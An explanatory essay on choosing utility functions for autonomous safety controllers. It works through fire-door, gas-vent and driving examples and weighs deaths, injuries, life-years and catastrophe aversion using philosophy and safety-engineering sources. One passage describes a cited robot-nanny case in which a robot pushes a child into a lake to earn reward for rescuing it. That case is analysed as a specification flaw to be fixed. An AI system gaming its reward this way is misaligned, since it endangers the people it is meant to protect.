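# Choosing a utility function for autonomous safety decisions: lives, injuries, cultures and time

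## What the controller maximises, and who decides it

A safety controller is the part of a machine that deals with danger while the rest does its ordinary work. Its usual options are to switch the machine into a lower-risk mode, give a warning signal, or change what the machine is doing (Gleirscher, 2020, *YAP*). Many controllers follow fixed instructions. A consequentialist controller instead predicts what each available action would lead to and takes the action whose expected consequences score best. To score them, it needs a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes.

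The outcomes of an emergency may include deaths, injuries, ruined property and effects that appear only years later. The utility function has to put all of these on a single scale or leave some out, and people have to make that choice before the emergency begins. Driverless cars have drawn most of the attention, but anyone who builds an autonomous controller for a chemical plant, an aircraft, a medical device or a rescue robot has to make the same choice.

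### The decision loop

A consequentialist safety controller detects a hazard, lists the actions open to it, predicts the outcomes of each action with their probabilities, scores those outcomes, and carries out the action with the best total. It then repeats the process with fresh sensor readings. Gleirscher illustrates where the numbers come from with a factory cell in which a robot arm carries work pieces between a workbench and a welder. A human operator loads the same workbench, so the arm can hit the operator.

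Detection in that cell relies on a light barrier and the arm's position. Detector errors can kill people. *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, a report by the US Environmental Protection Agency, covers systems that flood a room with gas to put out a fire. It includes a case at the Murray Ohio Manufacturing Company, where workers set off the system by doing installation work near a detector. In 1998 another such system discharged unexpectedly at a laboratory in Idaho, killing one person and causing life-threatening injuries to several others, according to the US Department of Energy's accident report (2014). A controller that treats every alarm as certain will sometimes respond to a fire that does not exist, so the probabilities it uses should include the chance of a false alarm.

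The actions in the robot cell include a monitored stop, a signal for the operator to leave and, once the arm has struck somebody, a complete shutdown with an emergency call. Carrying on as before also belongs on the list. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 machines designed around some ethical theory, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out that deciding not to act also has a moral side.

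For the prediction step, Gleirscher's model gives the operator a 90% chance of entering the cell when the rules permit it and, to account for human error, a 20% chance when they forbid it. The risk scores depend on the designer's judgement. While a person is close to the weld spot, a welding step counts as 10 units of risk and leaving the welder counts as 5. The engineers have to agree on one scale for all actions, because nothing in the factory fixes the size of a unit. They can then also score nuisance to the operator, energy use and the value of the robot's work.

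The comparison can be made before an emergency. In Gleirscher's method, a program searches the possible policies at the design stage, where each policy fixes an action for every situation. The chosen policy must meet the safety constraints, and no other policy may improve on it in one respect without doing worse in another. The controller on the factory floor only executes the chosen policy.

Predicting outcomes separately from scoring them has a practical benefit. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) simulated damaged walking robots that had to choose between a short hazardous route, a mixed route, a long easy detour and refusing the mission. One planner had learned only which option an ideal chooser would pick. The others used models that predicted how likely the robot was to get through and how long it would take. All the planners were limited to picking a bad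 route, one with a measured success rate below 70%, on at most 5% of missions on average. Under that limit, the planner without outcome predictions refused about 32% of missions on a four-legged robot, against 7 to 8% for the planners that had them. On a humanoid robot, the figures were 57% and 35 to 36%. When the limit tightened, the planners with predictions could switch to the detour, while the other could only refuse. Explicit prediction let Iqbal and Kumar change the accepted level of risk without retraining the predictive models, though they grant that a policy trained with the risk limit as an input might also learn to switch.

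### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers give "harm" and "hazard" fixed meanings. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) also uses a step between the two from the machinery standard ISO 12100, the hazardous situation, in which a person comes within the hazard's reach. A hot pipe in an empty room is a hazard. Somebody brushing past it is in a hazardous situation, and a burn is the harm.

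ISO/IEC defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, which leaves open how to combine them. The simplest method is to multiply them. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a hundred people then carries the same risk as a 1-in-10 chance of killing one person, because both amount to 0.1 expected deaths, though many people would not treat the two as equal.

The official definition of safety also contains a value judgement. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context based on the "current values of society". Britain's product safety office, OPSS, likewise separates assessing a risk from evaluating it, and the evaluation includes policy considerations such as public perception of the risk and how familiar or controllable it is.

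A tolerable level of risk works well as a target during design. ISO/IEC tell designers to keep reducing each risk until it is tolerable, and a designer can add a guard or change the layout. A controller in the middle of a fire can only choose from the actions on its list. If all of them leave somebody in grave danger, a threshold rules out every one, so the controller needs a ranking to identify the least bad action.

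### Expected utility

Expected utility theory supplies one. Its basic instruction, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Briggs (2014), who wrote the entry, defines this quantity as a weighted average of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, with the probability of each outcome as its weight. In symbols:

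$$EU(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(o_i \mid a)\, U(o_i)$$

Here $a$ is an action, such as closing a door, and $EU(a)$ is its expected utility. The symbols $o_1$ to $o_n$ stand for the $n$ possible outcomes. $P(o_i \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o_i$ if the controller takes action $a$; for any one action, these probabilities add up to 1. $U(o_i)$ is the number the utility function gives that outcome. The controller multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility, then adds up the results, which is the step marked by $\sum$. It does this for every action on its list and takes the action with the highest total.

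Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the ranking of the actions. A designer can therefore set "nobody hurt" to 0 and one death to −1, so that every other utility measures how bad an outcome is compared with a death. If only harm counts, and utility is severity with a minus sign, the action with the highest expected utility is also the one with the lowest total risk.

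### Rules, outcomes and the designer

A rule-following machine chooses without adding up the good and harm its actions would do. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, describes the easiest way to build one, in which the designer removes the forbidden actions from the machine's options so that it cannot break the rules. A recent example of a machine with fixed rules is SafeGate, which Obi and colleagues built for robots that take commands in ordinary language. It checks its rules in a set order and acts on the first one that fits. It refuses a command if there is a severe hazard that no precaution can prevent, asks a human if critical information is missing, and lets a command go ahead only if none of the rules for refusing or deferring fits. It never weighs the good that the command might do, whereas a consequentialist controller might accept the same severe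 hazard to avert something worse. Bench-Capon compares a consequentialist controller to a chess program, since both need a way to evaluate positions and a way to search through possible moves. The controller's weakness is that nobody can list all the possible moves outside chess. A set of rules has the same weakness, but if a disaster happens that nobody foresaw, the rule-follower counts as having done right because it kept to its rules, while the consequentialist machine chose wrongly, though perhaps excusably.

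In both cases the ethics come from a person. Bench-Capon's consequentialist agent is "supplied with a utility function", and the designer is responsible for choosing that function and for how the machine calculates consequences. This responsibility matters most after an accident, when the designer would have to defend a bad result by producing the machine's model of the situation, its utility function and its search method, and investigators could look for fault in each. Bench-Capon adds that "I maximised my expected utility" explains a machine's behaviour without excusing it, and that a particular preference can be hard to find in a complicated function. A designer can also introduce a preference by neglect, for example by never considering injuries and so giving them a weight of zero.

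Government agencies also place responsibility with people. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the cyber security agencies of the United States (CISA) and Australia (ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies, states that "humans are responsible for functional safety". The agencies also advise that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants, because these models can invent false information. That objection is to unreliable predictions, but a plant with a perfect predictor would still need somebody to choose the utility function.

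The person who does so has at least these choices to make:

- Whose outcomes count. The candidates include workers, rescuers, passers-by, the owner of the plant and people not yet born, and the designer has to say whether all of them count equally.
- Which harms count. A function can cover deaths alone, or add injuries, property, the environment and lost time.
- What weight each harm gets, including the severity weight of an injury, which is its badness as a fraction of the badness of a death.
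- What attitude to take to risk, for instance whether a small chance of a massacre is worse than a large chance of a single death when the expected number of deaths is the same.
- How far ahead the controller looks, and whether later outcomes count for less than immediate ones.

### A fire in a plant

Designers of fire systems already make choices of this kind, mostly as fixed delays. Carbon dioxide puts out a fire at concentrations that also kill people. American fire-safety guidance described in the EPA report recommends delaying both the gas and the automatic closing of the doors until people have had time to leave. On passenger vessels, the US Coast Guard requires a delay of at least 20 seconds for systems with more than 300 pounds of gas. SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, forbids automatic release except in systems that discharge directly at the fire. On land, US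 law (OSHA's *Fixed Extinguishing Systems*) requires an alarm early enough for employees to get out before the gas floods the space.

Each of these rules involves a trade-off, because a fire can grow while the system waits. The EPA counted 51 accidents between 1975 and the end of the 1990s in which discharges from such systems killed 72 people and injured 145. It did not count discharges that hurt nobody or people the systems saved, so we cannot tell from these figures whether 20 seconds is too long or too short.

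A consequentialist controller would weigh each fire individually instead of using a fixed delay. Suppose it detects a fire in a plant while one worker is still on the wrong side of the fire doors. Under option A, it closes the doors at once. The worker then dies with probability 0.9, and nobody else is harmed. Under option B, it waits until the worker is out. There is a 0.1 probability that an explosion happens first, killing five people, including the worker, and seriously injuring thirty others.

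| Action | Outcome | Probability | Deaths | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close the doors at once | The worker dies | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| A: close the doors at once | The worker survives | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: wait for the worker | Explosion | 0.1 | 5 | 30 |
| B: wait for the worker | Everybody gets out | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Let the utility function count deaths and nothing else, at −1 each. Then

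$$EU(A) = 0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 0 = -0.9$$

$$EU(B) = 0.1 \times (-5) + 0.9 \times 0 = -0.5$$

Option A costs 0.9 expected deaths and option B costs 0.5, so the controller waits.

The result depends partly on the predictions. The two options tie when the probability of an explosion is 0.18, because five times 0.18 is 0.9. A controller that estimated the probability at 0.1 when it was really 0.2 would pick the wrong option by its own utility function. Better sensors and models can reduce such errors.

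They cannot help with the rest, because even if every probability in the table is right, the result depends on a utility function that gives no weight to thirty serious injuries and treats five deaths in one explosion as exactly five times as bad as one death behind a door. Other choices on those two points reverse the result, so the controller closes the doors on the worker.

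## Counting lives saved and lives lost

The fire-door table had a single column for deaths. A rescue needs two columns, one for lives saved and one for lives lost, because an action that saves some people can kill others. Engineers might then tell the controller to save as many lives as it can, to cause as few deaths as it can, or to save the most lives for each life lost. A controller can act quite differently under these three instructions, even though they sound alike.

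### Saved, lost, net and ratio

Suppose poison gas is drifting from a leaking tank towards 100 people, all of whom will die if the controller does nothing. Opening a small vent would save 10 of them and kill 1 worker standing beside it. Opening a large vent would save all 100 and kill 20 other people downwind.

| Objective | Do nothing | Small vent | Large vent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives saved | 0 | 10 | 100 | Large vent |
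| Fewest deaths caused | 0 | 1 | 20 | Do nothing |
| Most lives saved minus deaths caused | 0 | 9 | 80 | Large vent |
| Most lives saved per death caused | undefined | 10 | 5 | Small vent |
| Fewest deaths from any cause | 100 | 91 | 20 | Large vent |

A controller that maximises lives saved opens the large vent, and would do so even if the vent killed 500 people, because it does not count the people it kills. A controller that minimises the deaths it causes does nothing and lets 100 people die. "Minimise deaths" can also mean minimising all deaths, whatever their cause. Here, that rule always ranks the options the same way as maximising net lives saved, because total deaths are 100 minus the net number saved.

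A controller that maximized the ratio of lives saved to lives lost would open the small vent. It has only one tank and one choice, so it would leave 90 people to die in order to spare 19. The ratio makes sense for actions that can be repeated, because ten small vents, each with its own 10 people to save, would save 100 people and kill 10, fewer than the large vent would kill. Another problem is that an option that saved one person and killed nobody would have an infinite ratio, so it would rank above an option that saved a thousand people and killed one.

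Some people will still prefer the small vent because they think killing is worse than failing to save. They can build that into the net count by giving each death the controller causes a weight $w$:

$$\text{score} = S - wD$$

where $S$ is the number of people saved and $D$ the number killed. With $w = 1$ this is the ordinary net count. The small vent overtakes the large one when $w$ passes 90/19, or about 4.7, and above 10 the controller does nothing. A designer who uses the ratio also gets the small vent, but without ever having to decide how much worse killing is.

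### The baseline problem

A person counts as saved only by comparison with a baseline in which they die. A controller that can worsen the baseline by putting people in danger can therefore earn credit for rescuing them. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) describes a robot nanny that pushes a child into a lake to collect the reward for a rescue. The paper assigns a utility of 0.5 to a rescued child and −0.2 to a child in the water. The penalty is small because a child in the water may not drown. A robot that is sure of its rescue skills therefore gains 0.3 from each push and rescue, and nothing from leaving the child alone.

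Averaging the scores over everything that has happened doesn't solve this. A history in which the robot rescues a child from the water averages 0.15, and so does the same history with a push and a second rescue added, so the robot has no reason to avoid the push. Yun and colleagues also tried a score based on blame. It gives 0 for rescuing a child who was already in the water, −0.15 for going home and leaving the child there, and −0.1 for a rescue followed by a push and another rescue. The robot gains nothing from a rescue, but it loses points for creating the danger or walking away from it. The penalties still look wrong, since abandoning a child in a lake scores only slightly worse than a push and a rescue.

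A simpler fix is to score only how people end up. If a dry child scores 0, a wet one −0.2 and a drowned one −1, pushing a child into the water can only lower the score, and no baseline is needed. But if the designer wants $w$ to be more than 1, someone again has to separate the people the controller killed from those it failed to save.

### Harm against a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, sort them by means of a default utility, which is a level of wellbeing set for each person. An action harms somebody if that person ends up below the default and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. The same three people turn the idea into an amount in *Quantifying Harm* (2022):

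$$h = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(d,\, u(o')) - u(o)\bigr)$$

Here $u(o)$ is the person's utility in the outcome that happened, $u(o')$ is their utility in the better outcome that the alternative would have brought, and $d$ is the default. If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest value any of them gives.

This works well in the lake example, where it gives the robot a reason to rescue the child and no reason to push them in. Suppose the child's default is staying dry, with a utility of 0. Pushing the child in and pulling them out again does 0.2 of harm, and leaving them alone does none. If the child has already fallen in, a robot that walks away does 0.8 of harm, because the child drowns, at −1, when a rescue would have left them wet, at −0.2.

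The causal test also covers people who would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp when a rebel group was about to kill everybody in it. If we only ask what would have happened without the bomb, the drone did no harm, because the rebels would have killed the refugees. The causal test lets us hold some facts fixed while we vary the action. If we hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill the refugees, the refugees would have lived if the drone had not fired.

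The results depend heavily on which alternatives the designer lists. In another of their cases, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car within 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob's default is to be unhurt, and the car caused him to end up worse off than that, so it harmed him. Beckers and colleagues reserve the term "strict harm" for cases where the alternative would not have turned out even worse. Carrying on would have injured Bob more badly, so the harm was not strict, which gives the manufacturer a defence. But Bob insists that the car should have alerted him and that he would have swerved round the obstacle. If that option is added to the list, and Bob drives as well as he thinks, the harm becomes strict. Beckers and colleagues use the definition here only to make clear what Bob and the manufacturer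 disagree about.

Whether a choice counts as harmful also depends on the default. Suppose a hospital could kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. By a plain net count, it should. Beckers and colleagues reply that if everybody's default is to continue in their current state of health, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody. This works only if the patients' default is to die of their illnesses. If their default is survival, by the same formula sparing Billy harms five people and killing him harms one. The result therefore depends on the designer choosing a default that fits the belief that hospitals may not kill people for their organs.

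A controller that only minimises harm also ignores any benefit above the default. Beckers and colleagues compare a medicine that keeps a patient stable, at utility 0.5, with an operation that either cures the patient, at utility 1, or kills them, with probability $p$. If the default is full health, the medicine does 0.5 of harm and the operation an expected $p$, so the controller chooses the operation whenever $p$ is below one half. If the patient has got used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm, and the controller rejects even an operation with a 99% chance of a cure. Beckers and colleagues consider this a merit, because it captures the idea that one should not gamble when a good enough result is certain. It would be disastrous in a rescue robot, because if the default for people under a collapsed building is that they die, leaving them there does no harm. A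 rescue robot would need to measure benefits separately, from their own threshold, as Beckers and colleagues suggest.

Beckers and colleagues also apply the theory to driving speed. In their invented figures, a car driven at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of killing its driver on a trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. They assign a utility of −1,000,000 to death, 1 to a quick safe trip and 0.9 to a slower safe trip. The slower car does better on both expected utility and expected harm, but most drivers prefer the faster one. Beckers and colleagues match the drivers' choice by treating the tiny probabilities as zero. That may describe how people think about a single journey, but a manufacturer should not copy it, because over 100 million trips about 50 more drivers would die at the faster speed.

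### Whether the numbers count

Surveys show wide support for saving the larger group, and every count so far relies on the assumption that saving 100 people is better than saving 10. Taurek (1977) doubts this in *Should the Numbers Count?* He imagines having a drug that can save either one person, David, or five others. If David were your friend, Taurek thinks you would be permitted to give him the drug. But friendship seems too weak a reason to override a real duty to save five people, so perhaps there was no such duty. David could also permissibly use the drug to save himself, and Taurek holds that if David may do this, anyone else may give it to him. Both arguments rest on his view that the losses of separate people do not add up, just as many people's mild headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. Taurek would flip a coin to give all six people an equal chance of being saved.

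Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David may put his own life first because it is his own, a reason that a stranger who could save him does not have. Friendship gives a similar permission, because people who lose somebody they love are harmed in a way that strangers are not. These replies are especially strong in the case of a controller, which has neither permission because it has no life or friends of its own.

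Parfit points out that we already add up losses within a single life. Someone might reasonably think fifty headaches would be worse for them than one migraine. If fifty people each have one of those headaches, there is about as much suffering, although nobody feels all of it. He ends with an appeal to equality: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that this last step doesn't follow. He compares rescues to votes in which everybody votes for their own survival. Majority rule treats voters as equals because it makes no difference who is in the majority, a property known as anonymity. But a unanimity rule is just as anonymous, since everybody has the same veto. Taurek's view resembles the unanimity rule, because five people cannot outvote David. Both views therefore treat people as equals.

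Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon argue that giving lives equal weight requires more than anonymity. If one person is in danger on each side, the rescuer may save either. If a second person is then added to one side and the rescuer may still save either side, the second person's life has made no difference to the decision, and it is hard to see how it has received equal weight. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, returns to this argument and to criticism of it by Michael Otsuka, who thinks that it implicitly adds up claims, since the second person tips the balance only together with the person already there. Muñoz objects instead that one extra vote often makes no difference under a two-thirds majority rule either, yet few people would say that the rule treats voters unequally. He suspects that no argument neutral between the two theories can settle the question.

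Taurek's view would still limit what a controller may do. As Muñoz reads him, a rescuer who can help with little sacrifice must save somebody, and may not save only one member of a group when saving the whole group would require no sacrifice from anyone.

We can justify waiting in the plant without adding up lives, because the worker has the most at stake. Closing the doors raises the worker's chance of death from 0.1 to 0.9, whereas waiting raises the chance for each of the other four people from 0 to 0.1. If the explosion killed ten people instead of five, waiting would lead to 1.0 expected deaths and closing the doors to 0.9. A controller that added up lives would then close the doors, but one that compared people's stakes one pair at a time would still wait.

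### Deaths caused and deaths allowed

Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics equally forbids a robot to injure a human being and to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Many people think killing is worse than letting someone die. Beckers and colleagues discuss a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so half of them die. A harsh one cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Doctors systematically prefer the mild treatment, even though 80% of patients survive with either.

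Richens, Beard and Thompson explain this with a formal definition of harm that compares each treatment with leaving the patient alone. Under this definition, the mild treatment harms nobody, while the harsh one harms the 10% of patients it kills who would have recovered by themselves. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who treated nobody would also harm nobody, and so would be rated better than one who used the harsh treatment. They make a cure the default and compare each treatment with all the alternatives, which gives 16% of patients harmed by the mild treatment and 20% by the harsh one. These figures still favor the mild treatment, which the doctors prefer, but by a much smaller margin.

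The choice of baseline matters just as much in the plant. If the fire doors stay open until the controller closes them, closing them is the intervention, and the controller causes the 0.9 expected deaths that follow. Giving those deaths extra weight only strengthens the case for waiting. Now suppose that everything else is the same, but a spring shuts the doors unless the controller holds them open. Holding them open is then the intervention, and a designer could say that the controller causes the 0.5 expected deaths in the explosion but only allows the worker's death. Under that description, the controller lets the doors shut if a death it causes counts for more than 1.8 times a death it allows.

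That is a good reason to distrust a large weight on deaths caused. It doesn't justify dropping the distinction entirely, because a controller with $w = 1$ and no other limits would take Billy's organs.

### When nobody knows who the victims will be

Designers are in a different position from somebody at the controls, and Francis and Karhu (2023) argue in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* that this sometimes permits them to program a machine to do what a human in the same situation would not be permitted to do. In their main example, three unconscious patients with blood types A, B and AB have the same disease. It will soon develop into one of three equally likely stages, the same for all of them, and each stage spares one blood type and kills the other two patients. A drug reverses this, curing the two who would have died and killing the one who would have lived. It has to be given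 to all three patients or to none.

Once the disease has developed, a doctor who gives the drug knowingly kills one healthy patient to save two, and most people would object. Now suppose engineers must decide irrevocably, before it develops, whether a medical robot will give the drug. They don't know who the victim would be, and the drug cuts each patient's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3. It seems permissible to program the robot to give it, even though the robot will then do what the doctor should not do.

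One objection is that the engineers should reject the drug now, because they already know they would judge it to be wrong whichever stage comes. Francis and Karhu answer by splitting the drug into three doses that each affect a single patient. The dose for Ali, the patient with blood type A, halves his risk, so a doctor who doesn't know the stage should surely give it. The same goes for the other two patients, and giving all three doses amounts to giving the original drug.

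The philosopher Johann Frick proposes a stricter test, in which every stage of a procedure must be justifiable to each person when it happens, including stages that a machine carries out. His example is an automatic process that picks ten out of a hundred paralysed children by lottery, kills them in medical experiments and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Starting the process seems wrong even though all the children might have accepted those odds beforehand. Francis and Karhu reply that only human decisions need justifying, and that starting this process may well be wrong for a different reason, which is that it kills children in order to use their bodies. They compare it with a button that kills ten children at random, after which doctors experiment on the bodies. That seems just as bad, although no particular child is picked out before being killed.

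There is also little point in writing a program that one ought later to override. If it would be wrong for a doctor to give the drug, an engineer watching the robot at the last moment ought to stop it. Francis and Karhu suggest either limiting the argument to machines that nobody can override or treating the program like a fair lottery, whose result people should respect after holding it. A plant with an emergency stop button would have to rely on the lottery answer, because people can override its machines.

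Other objections are to letting machines make such decisions at all. Some killings seem wrong partly because of something about the killer, such as an intention to use somebody as a means. A machine may have no such intentions, so an act forbidden to a person might become permissible when a machine does it. One way to avoid this is to base the limits on the victim's right not to be killed, which is the same whoever or whatever does the killing. Some philosophers add that society should entrust these choices only to agents that can recognise a moral reason and care about getting the decision right, which present machines cannot do. Others worry that nobody will be answerable to the victims. These are reasons to hesitate, but if the machine would kill fewer people overall, rejecting it for lack of accountability means accepting more deaths in order to have somebody to hold responsible.

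The argument from unknown victims is weaker when some people are more likely than others to be the victim. The plant's designers cannot name the worker who will be behind the fire doors, but they can guess that it will be somebody from maintenance rather than accounts, so the rule may not be in everyone's interest. They also cannot rely on the situation being rare. Francis and Karhu point out that if each car has a 0.01% chance of ever facing a certain kind of collision, the chance that none of 100,000 cars will face it is about 0.0045%. A published program can also change what people do. Francis and Karhu suggest that if police robots were known to answer every kidnapping with lethal force against everyone involved, including hostages, this might prevent kidnappings altogether. In a plant, a published program could instead increase the danger, because workers who know that the doors will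 always stay open for them may take longer to leave.

### Lives or years of life

Counting lives treats the deaths of a child and a ninety-year-old as equal losses. The alternative is to count the years each person could still expect to live. The main argument for counting years is that a person who dies with more life ahead loses more. Three people who each have 10 years left have 30 between them, so a controller that counted years would let them die to save one child with 70. Health economists use a related measure, the quality-adjusted life-year, to compare treatments.

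In the plant, this makes the decision depend on the worker's age. Suppose the other four people each have 45 years left and the worker has $L$. The expected loss is $0.9L$ years if the controller closes the doors and $0.1(L + 180)$ years if it waits. These are equal when $L$ is 22.5, so the controller waits if the worker has more than 22.5 years left and closes the doors if the worker has fewer, as many people in their late sixties would.

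Counting the years of life saved gives each year equal weight, whoever lives it. But the rule fails Muñoz's test of anonymity, because swapping an old person in one group with a young person in the other can change which group the controller saves. It also further disadvantages people who are already ill or poor, since they tend to die earlier. Germany forbids automated cars to weigh people by personal features, which would rule out weighing them by age. A controller in a smoke-filled building also often could not tell people's ages.

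Officials sometimes give some people more weight than others, but not to account for the years they have left. In *Numerical Risk Assessment and Land Use Planning*, Carter, Hirst and colleagues (2001) describe how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), where they worked, assesses proposed buildings near hazardous sites. Assessors multiply the number of people expected in a building by 2 if they would be children or elderly, and divide it by 4 if they would be workers. Doubling both the youngest and the oldest makes sense as an allowance for vulnerability, but not as a count of remaining years.

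### Many deaths at once

Many people find one disaster that kills five worse than five accidents that kill one person each. HSE takes this view in its planning advice, where it attaches weight to the risk if an accident at a proposed development might cause a large number of casualties. The simplest way to put such an aversion into a utility function is to raise the number of deaths $N$ to a power $k$:

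$$U = -N^k$$

With $k = 1$, every death counts equally. With $k = 0$, any number of deaths is as bad as one, which is close to how Parfit reads Taurek. When $k$ is above 1, each additional death in the same event counts for more than the one before.

In the plant example, counting deaths alone, closing the doors scores $-0.9$ whatever $k$ is, because only one person can die. Waiting scores $-0.1 \times 5^k$. The two are equal when $5^k = 9$, so

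$$k = \frac{\ln 9}{\ln 5} \approx 1.37$$

Below that the controller waits for the worker, and above it the controller closes the doors.

An exponent of 1.37 is modest by the standards of industrial safety. Carter and colleagues use a measure called the risk integral, which starts from a curve showing, for each number of deaths $N$, how often accidents that kill at least $N$ people are likely to happen. They multiply the height of the curve by $N$ at every point and take the area underneath. For a site with only one possible accident, which kills $N$ people with yearly frequency $f$, the result is $fN^2/2$, so the measure in effect squares the number of deaths. An accident that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years then counts a hundred times as much as one that kills a single person every 100 years, although both cause 0.01 expected deaths a year. Carter and colleagues call this a "substantial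 allowance for numerical risk aversion" and consider it appropriate for chemical sites, but note that their paper doesn't state HSE policy. With an exponent of 2, the controller in the plant would shut the doors on the worker.

There are good reasons to fear large accidents more. A disaster can overwhelm the local hospital, so that people die who would otherwise have recovered, and it can destroy a whole community or rescue crew. But a controller can predict many of these effects and count them as separate outcomes. If it does, and the designer also adds an exponent to allow for them, the controller counts them twice.

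An exponent above 1.37 also leads to more deaths, because it favors closing the doors. Over 1,000 fires like this one, a controller that always closed the doors would lose about 900 people, and one that always waited would lose about 500. Anyone who chooses such an exponent has to justify the 400 extra deaths. Even at 1.37, each victim of the explosion counts for about 1.8 times as much as somebody who dies alone behind a door, which is hard to reconcile with counting each person equally.

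## Weighing injuries against deaths

So far the thirty serious injuries in the plant have counted for nothing. If each one has a severity weight $w$, the expected cost of waiting for the worker is

$$0.1 \times (5 + 30w) = 0.5 + 3w$$

measured in deaths. Closing the doors still costs 0.9, so the two options tie when $w$ is about 0.133. The controller waits if it takes more than seven and a half serious injuries to equal one death, and shuts the doors on the worker if it takes fewer.

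### From an impact to a number

To count injuries, a controller first predicts what will physically happen to each person, such as the speed at which a car will hit them or the heat they will receive from a fire. It turns that prediction into a probability for each class of injury, multiplies each probability by the weight of the class, and adds up the results:

$$C(a) = \sum_i \sum_k P_i(k \mid a)\, w_k$$

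Here $C(a)$ is the expected cost of action $a$, $P_i(k \mid a)$ is the probability that person $i$'s worst injury falls in class $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that class, with death at 1.

Road-safety researchers usually classify injuries by the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which grades each injury as 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) or 6 (unsurvivable). A person's maximum score, or MAIS, is the grade of their worst injury, or 0 if they are unhurt. Someone with one serious injury therefore has the same MAIS as someone with four serious injuries.

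The probabilities generally come from logistic regression on accident data, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains. This produces an S-shaped curve that rises with the violence of the impact. *HABIT* (2025), a benchmark that tests self-driving software against simulated pedestrians, uses this one for a pedestrian hit at $v$ metres per second:

$$P(\text{MAIS 3 or more}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3.164 - 0.288v}}$$

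At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the probability of an injury of level 3 or more is 0.43, and braking to half that speed cuts it to 0.15. If every such injury were exactly level 3, with the American weight of 0.105, braking would prevent harm equivalent to about 0.03 deaths. The true reduction is larger because "3 or more" includes critical injuries and deaths. The curve also gives a 4% chance of serious injury at zero speed, so a controller that applied it to many gentle contacts would overestimate the injuries they cause.

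Separating the levels requires a curve for each threshold. The probability of exactly level 3 is the probability of 3 or more minus the probability of 4 or more. If the curve for a milder injury falls below the curve for a worse one, this subtraction gives a negative probability. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) reproduces a set of curves for rear-end collisions in which the curve for level 1 or more fits poorly with the curves for worse injuries when the crash changes a car's speed by more than 85 km/h.

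The harm in a crash depends on which parts of the vehicles collide, as well as on speed. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each vehicle into sections and gives every pair of sections its own severity function. The risk is the average severity over all the positions, angles and speeds the other vehicle might have, and a car can compute it quickly enough to use while driving. *Will it stop?* (2026), a test of automatic emergency brakes, includes the chance that the safety system fails. It multiplies the probability of a failed intervention at a given approach speed by the probability of injury in a crash at that speed. This overstates the harm whenever the brakes act late but still slow the car.

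American police reports sort injuries differently, using five classes called KABCO: killed, incapacitating injury, non-incapacitating injury, possible injury and property damage only. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has four severity classes and puts deaths in the same top class as life-threatening injuries that the victim may survive. A designer who used that top class unchanged would give a death and a survivable injury in it the same score, and so would have no severity weight to choose between them.

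### Where the official weights come from

Health economists have two closely related ways to put injuries and deaths on one scale. Quality-adjusted life-years multiply each year of life by its quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. Disability-adjusted life-years count the years a person loses by dying early, plus the years they live with an injury multiplied by a disability weight. Researchers have estimated these weights from surveys in several countries.

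Either measure yields a severity weight. Suppose a person has 40 years left and an injury permanently lowers their quality of life from 1 to 0.9. They lose 4 of their 40 quality-adjusted years, so the injury is a tenth as bad as death. A broken leg that halves their quality of life for one year loses them half a year, which gives a weight of 0.0125. For someone with 10 years left, the same broken leg has a weight of 0.05, because they would lose fewer years by dying. A controller that used these individual weights but counted every death as 1 would give the older person's broken leg four times as much weight as the younger person's. Official weights avoid this by using one average for everybody in a class.

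The American weights come from this method. In *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*, Trottenberg and Rivkin (2011) explain that the value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay for small reductions in risk, but that no research could credibly estimate this amount for every possible injury. The US Department of Transportation therefore used a study in which Rebecca Spicer and Ted Miller rated each type of transport injury by its severity and duration. The weight for each AIS level is the share of remaining quality-adjusted life that its victims lose, with later years discounted at 4%.

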